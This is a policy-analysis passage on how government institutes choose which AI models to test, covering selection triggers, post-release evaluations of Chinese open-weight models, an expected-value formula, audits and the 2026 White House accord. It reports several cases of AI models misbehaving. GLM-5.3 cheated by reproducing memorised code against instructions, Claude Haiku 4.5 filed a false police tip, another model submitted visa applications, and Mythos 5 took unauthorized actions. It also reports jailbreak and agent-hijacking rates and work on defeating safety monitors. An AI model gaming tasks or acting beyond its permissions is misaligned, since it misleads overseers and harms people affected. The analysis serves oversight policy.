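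- A small company has distilled a leading model into an open-weight one, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and kept much of its hacking ability.
- A research institute has trained a biology model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that could help an expert design a dangerous virus.

The compute figure for the biology model is realistic. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. President Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

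In the table, the compute trigger is the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the capability trigger is a cheap screening test covering both hacking and biology. The size trigger is $500 million in annual revenue, and the behaviour trigger is a high rate of cheating on agent tasks.

| Model | Worth a full test? | Compute | Capability | Company size | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | Yes | Selected | Selected | Selected | Missed if it rarely cheats |
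| Large company's ordinary chatbot | No | Wasted test | Passed over | Wasted test | Wasted test if it often cheats |
| New laboratory's leading model | Yes | Selected | Selected | Missed | Missed if it rarely cheats |
| Distilled open-weight model | Yes | Missed | Selected | Missed | Selected if it often cheats |
| Specialised biology model | Yes | Missed | Selected | Missed | Missed, as it doesn't work as an agent |
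| *Can officials know before release?* | | Yes, often before training | Only with early access or a good forecast | Yes, before training | Only with early access |

The capability trigger classifies every model in the table correctly, partly because the table is based on the assumption that the screen works and covers the right fields. The NSA's cyber threshold would miss the biology model. A general benchmark of coding and reasoning would miss it too, because a model that reads and writes genomes can't answer the benchmark's questions.

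Combining triggers has limited benefit. California's heaviest duties apply only when a developer has both a large training run and high revenue. That rule would exclude the ordinary chatbot, but it would catch only one of the four models worth testing. Requiring either condition instead of both would also catch the new laboratory's model. It would still miss the distilled model and the biology model, because compute and revenue are both tied to large sums of money, and neither model cost much to train.

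A behaviour test would also select the distilled model if that model cheated as often as the open-weight models in Gray Swan's tracker. Officials would need a biology screen to find the biology model, and early access from a research institute that may never have dealt with a testing body. If the institute published the weights first, the screen would come too late.

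## Developers and models that go untested

Government bodies rarely see several kinds of model before release, including biology models from research institutes. The largest group comes from Chinese developers, who publish the most capable open-weight models and have no known agreement with UK AISI or CAISI. Both bodies test some of these models, but only after release.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have little reason to seek an access agreement, because they would have to give an unreleased model to a foreign government whose testers include national security specialists. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The White House scheme doesn't solve this problem,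 because it leaves out open-weight models.

EU law covers Chinese models on the EU market, and providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. But CEPS, a Brussels think tank, points out in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that the EU's border doesn't stop downloads. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, yet people could still download the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A fine may worry a company much less if its European users download its models than if it sells them services.

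For models that government institutes don't test, the developer's own testing is the main check before release. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, warned in August 2026 that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

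The delay does not seem to have achieved much. A month after the weights came out, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs support from elsewhere. Some comes from the private testing firm Irregular, which put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

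### What governments test after release

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. Without an agreement with the company, testers can reach a closed model only through the company's service, so an open-weight model is in this respect easier to examine.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI first tested DeepSeek's early models, then Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026, UK AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. That month, UK AISI and CAISI also published a joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

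| Model | Published | Tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | NIST, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Eight benchmarks in four fields | 50.5% and 40.0% on two sets of hacking tasks, against 65.6% and 73.5% for GPT-5 |
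| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 32% on a set of hard hacking puzzles, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and resistance to hijacking | 39% on the same puzzles |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts each, and simulated network attacks | Four to seven months behind the best closed models |
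| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | 41 tasks attacking part of the Chrome browser, and ten attempts at a 32-step network attack | Full control in none of the 41 tasks, against 20 on average for the best models; step 17 of the network attack on average, against 28.5 |

These tests check what developers claim. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro matching American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's report gave users information they could not have got from the developer.

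To convert scores into a lag in months, CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, then looks up when American models reached the same ability. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time. The gap between the models varies widely by field, which a single score doesn't show. The two models scored 97% and 100% on one set of competition mathematics, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many hacking puzzles as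 DeepSeek's model.

The Kimi K3 test came at an unusually useful time. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, and the two governments published their findings on 23 July. They could not make Moonshot wait, and the way the company hosted the model limited them to a few tests. But a developer that first offers a model as a service gives outsiders some time to examine it before taking the irreversible step of publishing its weights.

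### What a late test cannot prevent

If testers find a problem with a closed model after release, the developer can still monitor users, add classifiers, ban accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options, as UK AISI notes, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Refusals may not prevent much misuse even when nobody removes them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, including those that used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on software.

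Attackers can download the weights of GLM-5.3 and use the model to build exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments that Epoch AI ran with the model on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes in its code before the updates reach users. GLM-5.3 worked out the weaknesses from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and passwords from a user who merely opened a web page. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, weeks after the weights had come out.

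Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questioned whether the danger is as great as these results suggest, arguing that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. An attacker with a Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get people to visit the malicious page. Defenders can also use the same models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

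Lambert became more nervous after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, though he largely stood by his view. A few quiet weeks are weak evidence of safety, because attackers don't announce which model they used, but the quiet does count against the prediction that an open-weight model with these skills would cause an immediate disaster.

### How much warning a test of leading models gives

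Governments that can't test Chinese models before release can still learn something about them by testing American models. If open-weight models match the abilities of the best closed model some months later, defenders can use tests of the closed model to anticipate what attackers will soon be able to download. UK AISI calls this delay a "preparation time".

In early December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap using the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to match that score, 93 days earlier. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking, based on GLM-5.3's results (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

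The choice of field probably accounts for much of the difference. *Open-weight models* gives Epoch AI's May estimate of the lag in general ability as four months, so Epoch AI's cyber figure isn't higher just because it measures lags more strictly than Raschka does. The lead in hacking may be shrinking, however. UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026.

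Defenders also have less time than the three-month figure implies, because Raschka's 93 days include the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights. Anyone could download a model equally good by this measure 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released. Other leading open-weight models lagged by between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) when they were released.

UK AISI gave such a warning in mid-April 2026, when it published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the open-weight model that reached the same level, and Z.ai was due to publish its weights in late August. Defenders who acted on UK AISI's findings therefore had about four and a half months before the weights were due. In July, UK AISI cautioned that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

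A test before release can give more warning than these public comparisons suggest because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score earlier with private models. But the warning is useful only if it reaches the people who protect hospitals, banks and software. Most of them get no extra time if officials keep the results classified or share them only with the developer.

### Why safeguards and behaviour need separate tests

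Capabilities spread from one developer to another fairly predictably, but safeguards and behaviour depend on how each company trains its models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. Testers who examined only the American models would have badly underestimated DeepSeek's weaknesses.

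Test results for one Chinese developer's models don't predict those for another's. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory when looking for weaknesses in software, even though the firm had told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. The cheating rates Gray Swan reported, which range from under 1% to over 60%, are further evidence that behaviour varies widely between models.

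How much it matters that a model goes untested depends on who is using it. A criminal can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the strength of its original safeguards matters little, and the forecast from leading models covers most of what defenders need to know. A company that uses the model to handle its email needs to know whether a stranger's message can hijack it, and only a test of that model can show this.

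### Open-weight models from elsewhere, and companies without agreements

Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. No government test of the model appears to be public, and Amazon is not among CAISI's announced partners. In its post-release evaluations, CAISI focuses on Chinese models and uses American ones mainly for comparison. An American open-weight model can therefore go untested both before and after release, even though its developer would be much easier to approach than Moonshot or Z.ai.

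The gap in testing probably matters little for Ergo. When Amazon released it, attackers could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's general index, so Ergo gave them few new abilities. This argument would fail for a model that was weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field, and only testing in that field can rule that out.

The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October, The Next Web reported. Mistral took part in the Bletchley commitment but has no announced agreement with CAISI. Because Mistral is based in Paris, the AI Office can demand documents or access from it and collect a fine far more easily than it could with a company in Beijing. However, the Office has not yet announced an evaluation of any model.

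UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because it thought each might be the best open-weight model at hacking. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means models from second-tier developers miss the closest testing both before and after release. The best safeguard for these models is that a stronger open-weight model has usually been tested already.

Closed models from companies without agreements are harder to measure because testers face the commercial product's safeguards, but they are easier to correct after release. Meta was one such company in June, when it was still negotiating.

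### Small, older and modified models

Small models don't get the most thorough tests because government bodies concentrate on the most advanced systems. Developers often sell a small model alongside a larger one, and the two may behave differently, even though testers can reasonably assume that the larger one is more capable.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic had released the previous year, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with others in which Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

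One incident shows only that a small model can do something like this. It does not show how often Haiku 4.5 does it or whether larger models do it less, and Mythos 5 took more serious unauthorized actions in UK AISI's tests that same month. It is also unclear whether a government test before release would have helped, since even a long test can miss rare behaviour.

Testing older models is less important for measuring capability, because their successors' results set a rough upper limit. But weaker models can be cheap enough to run many times. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding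 at least once. But repetition doesn't help if the model can't do one of the required steps, and on a real network every failed attempt might alert the defenders.

Modified versions are a larger problem, because serious attackers are likely to use them. CAISI tested the developer's version of GLM-5.2 but not a version with its refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. EU law usually doesn't apply to the people who make such versions.

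Testers can account for the most common modification, removing a model's refusals, by measuring what the model can do without them. These tests miss abilities that someone adds later by training the model on specialist data. UK AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimated the abilities of the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

Even an unmodified model can behave differently depending on where it runs. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines and warned that Z.ai's service, or another company's, might give different results, especially for safeguards. A customer who reads CAISI's report may therefore be using a product with stronger or weaker safeguards than the version CAISI tested.

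### Specialised biological models

Specialised biological models fall outside nearly every selection rule, so their developers' own protections matter more. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, or give access only to approved users.

UK AISI examined both protections, data filtering and restricted access, in October 2026. It found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models removed the intended abilities with little other damage, but that someone with the weights and the missing data might be able to restore them through further training. UK AISI also tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. The more reliably agents can do this, the less a developer gains by restricting access to the original tool.

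A government can therefore reduce this gap somewhat, without finding every biology model, by testing whether the general-purpose models it already sees before release can rebuild or retrain the specialised ones. But this doesn't replace testing a new biological model that can do something no published tool can. Such a model would probably be most useful to people who already have laboratory skills, so fewer people could misuse it than could misuse a hacking agent, though a single success might do far more harm.

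### Models used only inside a company

A model that a company keeps for internal use has no launch date to set a deadline for review, and its developer can argue that the research exemption in EU law applies. Access agreements help somewhat. NIST says CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, but these may have been awaiting launch, and the company still decides which internal models to show.

Governments can also test the controls around a model instead of the model itself. In July 2026 UK AISI described early lessons from trying to defeat the monitoring systems that leading companies use internally. A good monitor can catch misbehaviour by several models, including ones that no outsider has examined, so testing monitors may be a better use of specialists' time than testing every internal version of a model.

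The Hugging Face breach showed that internal models matter more than one would expect from their small number of users. Tests of released models give little warning about internal ones. Open-weight models tend to arrive months after a closed model with similar abilities, so governments may already have tested a comparable model. But a company's newest internal model may be more capable than any model governments have seen.

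## Proposals for dividing scarce testing capacity

A testing body that decides to examine more biology models, or a company's internal systems, has to take staff from another test. The change is worthwhile only if the new test would do more good than the old one. Officials can roughly estimate how much good each test would do by multiplying a few quantities.

### The value of a test

A test does good if the model has a dangerous property that nobody has found yet, the test finds it, and someone then acts on the finding. The expected value of testing a model is therefore

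*V* = *p* × *d* × *c* × *H* − *K*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has an undetected dangerous property, and *d* is the chance that the test finds the property if present. *c* is the chance that the finding changes what happens, for instance because the developer delays the release, and *H* is the harm that this change would avoid. *K* is the value of what the institute gives up to run the test. When its specialists are fully occupied, that is mainly the other test they could have run.

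Capability mostly affects *p* and *H*. But *p* covers only undiscovered dangers, so a very capable model may have a low *p* if its developer has already examined it for months.

The formula leaves out some effects of testing, such as delaying a harmless model because of a mistaken finding, or teaching evaluators something they will use on later models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators already choose what to assess partly by expected risk and partly by what they would learn, such as whether a developer would allow a new kind of access.

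### An invented example

Suppose an institute has six weeks of specialist time before three models come out. A full test takes all six weeks and finds a dangerous property, if the model has one, 80% of the time. A screening takes two weeks and finds it 50% of the time, so the institute can either test one model fully or screen all three. These figures are invented.

| Model | *p* | *c* | *H* | Value of a full test | Value of a screening |
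|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model | 10% | 40% | 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Open-weight model slightly behind it | 20% | 50% | 100 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Specialised biology model | 5% | 30% | 400 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

The leading model's developer has tested it thoroughly and can still correct it after launch, so a government test would prevent less harm. The open-weight model's developer has done less testing and can't recall the weights. The biology model is probably harmless, but misuse of it could be catastrophic, and its makers hardly know the institute. Both plans take six weeks, so the table omits the time required.

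A full test of the most capable model is worth the least of the three full tests, and less than half as much as a full test of the open-weight model. Screening all three models is worth more than any single full test, with a total value of 10.0. That total is 20 × *d*, where *d* is the share of dangers the screen finds, so screening is worth less than the best full test if the screen finds fewer than 40% of the dangers.

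New information can change the ranking. If early scores showed that the leading model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, officials might raise its *p* from 10% to 30%. A full test of it would then be worth 9.6, more than any other full test but less than screening all three models, which would be worth 14.0.

No institute knows these numbers with any precision, and *c* is probably the hardest to guess, so the ranking is only approximate. But to guess *c* even roughly, officials have to consider whether anyone would act on the result, which is not a factor in compute or capability thresholds.

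### Screening many models and studying a few

UK AISI's three-tier pilot is one version of this plan. The example favors the plan by assuming that a screening result is as likely to change the outcome as a full test result. A developer with a launch date can dispute an automated score more easily than weeks of expert work. If screening results changed the outcome half as often, the three screenings would be worth only 5.0, and the institute would do better to study the open-weight model.

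An institute that screens every model has to reserve time for full tests of the models it flags. For example, if it has 60 specialist-weeks a quarter and spends one screening each of 24 new models, it has 36 left, enough for six full tests at six specialist-weeks each. It could set the pass mark so that the screen flags about six models, but in a quarter with ten dangerous models, at least four would not get a full test.

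Brundage and colleagues propose varying the depth of audits by developer, using four "AI Assurance Levels". They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. Companies closest to the state of the art would soon move to the second, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

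This plan gives the most capable models the deepest scrutiny, which the example shows can be a mistake. Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a biology model could qualify despite poor general scores. They would also consider letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. They warn that a sudden demand for audits, created by a threshold, could encourage auditors to "churn out" poor ones, and that some start-ups might give up on launching a product.

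### Tests after a jump or an incident

Officials could also start a review when they see signs that something has changed. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would cover the rest. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

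A trigger based on a jump in capability works only if officials compare each new model with the right earlier one. Suppose they test any model that scores at least 10% better than the one before. A developer that improves its model by 5% in each of ten releases ends up 63% ahead without triggering a test. Comparing each release with the last model that the institute tested fully would trigger a test at the second release.

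*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an incident prompted the first "action" of the administration's new AI task force. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. By mid-October the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was telling developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An incident report could lead to a government test, though not automatically.

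Legislators would have to decide which incidents count. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines them to include loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights. A theft is a good reason to test the model quickly because the thief can run it without the developer's filters, even though the theft reveals nothing about how dangerous the model is.

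One weakness of testing in response to incidents is that the first incident happens before the test. Developers also control much of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that bad publicity about incidents could encourage companies to obscure them, and a company that expects weeks of extra testing after each report has another reason not to report. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, said after the summer's breaches that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with a power to investigate (LawAI). An institute could also reward developers for reporting incidents by reserving its longest investigations for those that outsiders discover first.

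### Choosing some models at random

Only random selection would let officials estimate what their usual triggers miss. Tax authorities similarly use random audits to learn how much evasion their targeted audits miss.

Estimating the share of dangerous models that an institute's trigger passes over would take a long time. If the institute fully tested 30 randomly chosen models from this group and found nothing dangerous, the true share could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At one test a month, that would take two and a half years, and the models would have changed a great deal by then. Screening randomly chosen models instead of fully testing them would be quicker, but it would miss any dangers the screen can't detect.

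A chance of being tested can also deter carelessness. A developer that saves *G* by skipping a safety measure has a financial reason not to skip it if

*q* × *L* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss that follows. If skipping the measure saves $2 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the loss has to exceed $20 million. An AI Office fine could be that large. UK AISI can't impose fines, so the loss would consist mainly of embarrassment, and only if the institute published the result.

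However, most randomly chosen models will be ordinary, which makes random tests hard to defend when an institute has only a few dozen specialists. Developers can also refuse a random test where access is voluntary. It still seems reasonable to use a small share of the screening budget, perhaps a tenth, on random tests to check whether the trigger works. Choosing models at random for full tests makes less sense until the institutes are larger.

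### Whether published criteria invite gaming

An institute could publish its criteria in enough detail for outsiders to apply them, and give a short reason for each model it tested or turned down. Outsiders could then tell whether it had skipped a model because the risk was low or because the developer refused access. The Federation of American Scientists' plan includes a similar proposal for trusted partners in the American scheme.

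The risk that developers will game the process depends on what the institute publishes. Developers can easily prepare for published test questions, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and keep some methods private. Criteria for choosing models are often harder to exploit, especially if they are based on training compute, which a developer can't cut as easily as it can lower a benchmark score.

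Sharp cutoffs make the problem worse. If a score of 50 guarantees a test, a developer whose model scores 51 has a strong reason to bring it down to 49. An institute could instead raise the chance of a test by two percentage points for each point of score. Lowering the score from 51 to 49 would then reduce that chance by only four percentage points, so the developer would have little reason to do it.

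Publishing the reasons for individual choices carries a different risk, because attackers could learn which model officials consider dangerous. An institute can avoid most of this risk by waiting until the developer has fixed the problem, or by giving only a general reason, such as "large increase in capability" or "open weights". The case for keeping the selection criteria secret is weak, provided that the tests stay secret and the cutoff isn't sharp.

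### Mandatory access

All these methods work better if the institute can choose from every model within its jurisdiction. A legal right of access would allow that, and the power to delay a release would also raise *c*.

American attempts to create such powers made little progress in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September. That day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Senator Ted Cruz objected.

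Mandatory access would also make evaluators freer to criticise. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who need a developer's cooperation to test its next model may feel pressure to soften their conclusions about the current one. But a company forced to give access might provide only what the law requires, while a willing one may also lend its engineers' time. Mandatory access wouldn't add testers, so an institute with the right to examine every model but enough staff for only a handful would need a good selection rule even more than it does now.

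A reserve power to compel access would keep most of the benefits of cooperation. The institute would ask first, and could use the power if the developer refused and the institute gave written reasons for wanting to test the model.

### Finding more testers

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing frontier models at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. To expand this workforce without lowering its standards, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

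Some developers prefer an industry body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation similar to FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator. By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body could pay industry salaries, but it would give the largest developers influence over the tests their smaller competitors have to pass.

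The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a new private sector of assessors is necessary. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones starting from scratch. This argument is persuasive for those five but much less so for the many smaller developers whose models nobody tests.

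Every plan draws on the same small pool of experts, at least at first. A new auditing firm that hires ten people from UK AISI adds no experts to the total. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so better methods may matter as much as more staff. In the formula, *d* falls if evaluators keep using old tests on new models.

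### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies made the largest recent promise of extra scrutiny when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process. Mascellino reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

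Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed on the text. No Chinese or European developer signed either. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the idea and circulated the draft. Three months earlier, Meta was the company that officials were pressing to accept federal review.

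The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form the internal teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee review by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, then release several models before the auditor reports.

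Two companies had started earlier. In October Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's, and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and presented them as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this claim is plausible, but says the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

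These audits check whether a company's controls work, not what a particular model can do, but they could still help governments decide what to test. A good audit lowers the chance that the company's next model has an undetected danger, so an institute could move some staff to developers outside the accord. This would leave the most capable models with less scrutiny if the audit was poor.

### When the developer pays the auditor

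The value of the audits depends heavily on whether the auditors are independent, but the accord has each company hire its own. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for such contracts may drift into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. An auditor who wants the contract renewed may give the client the benefit of the doubt, even without meaning to.

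Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation.

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is harder for a small organisation to meet, because one large contract can pay for much of its staff. A big consultancy could lose the contract more easily, though it may have other business with the same client. Evaluators can also depend on a developer for access, since one that specialises in frontier models has little work without access to them.

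Insurers could pay auditors instead, or regulators could pay them from a common pool. Brundage and colleagues think both options deserve attention because insurers and regulators want an accurate assessment of risk more than a satisfied client. But an insurer has a financial reason to care only about the losses it covers, and a catastrophe could far exceed them. A pool funded by an industry levy avoids that problem. If each of the six signatories paid $5 million a year, the pool would receive $30 million a year, slightly more than the White House requested for CAISI for 2027. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

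Developers should not choose their own auditors, no matter who pays. A company that pays into a shared pool but picks its auditor from a list can still avoid the strictest one. Government selection would solve this but could make the choice political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Publishing the qualifications auditors need and assigning qualified auditors at random would limit the influence of both companies and officials.

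### Dividing the work between countries

National institutes could also cover more models by testing different ones. In the invented example, a second, independent full test of the open-weight model would raise the chance of finding a danger from 80% to 96%. That would add 1.6 to the value, while a full test of the biology model would add 4.8. The gain from repeating the test would be even smaller if both institutes used similar methods and missed the same dangers.

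Brundage and colleagues report that governments already specialise to some extent, often concentrating on risks that match their own priorities and expertise. They also report that nine members of the international network, including Singapore, Japan, France and the United Kingdom, announced a joint test of AI agents in July 2025.

Germany is the latest country to set up an institute. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create one for AI security. It began as a small core drawing on the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), and by early August it was exchanging technical knowledge with partners in France and Britain and with the AI Office. Its mandate is still unsettled. LawAI argues that the institute should look beyond the EU's class of models with systemic risk and include specialised models that could cause comparable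 harm, such as genome models that could help someone design a pathogen. LawAI also warns that too broad a definition could overextend the institute.

Germany's most useful international contribution would probably be to test biology models that nobody else has examined. Other institutes already concentrate on the leading general-purpose models, so a German team would add less by repeating their cyber tests.

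The institute's place in government could make developers reluctant to give it access. BNetzA helps enforce the AI Act in Germany, and LawAI points out that BNetzA could, in theory, use information a developer had shared voluntarily to ask the Commission to act against that developer. LawAI suggests that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies. That would reassure companies, but it would also keep specific warnings from the officials best placed to act on them.

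Dividing the work also requires governments to trust one another's results and share them quickly. Britain's 17 days without access in September show how fast such an arrangement can break down. An institute that has stopped testing for a risk because a partner covers it can't rebuild its team in that time. Each country therefore has a reason to keep some of its own capacity for the risks it considers most serious, even though this means testing some models twice.
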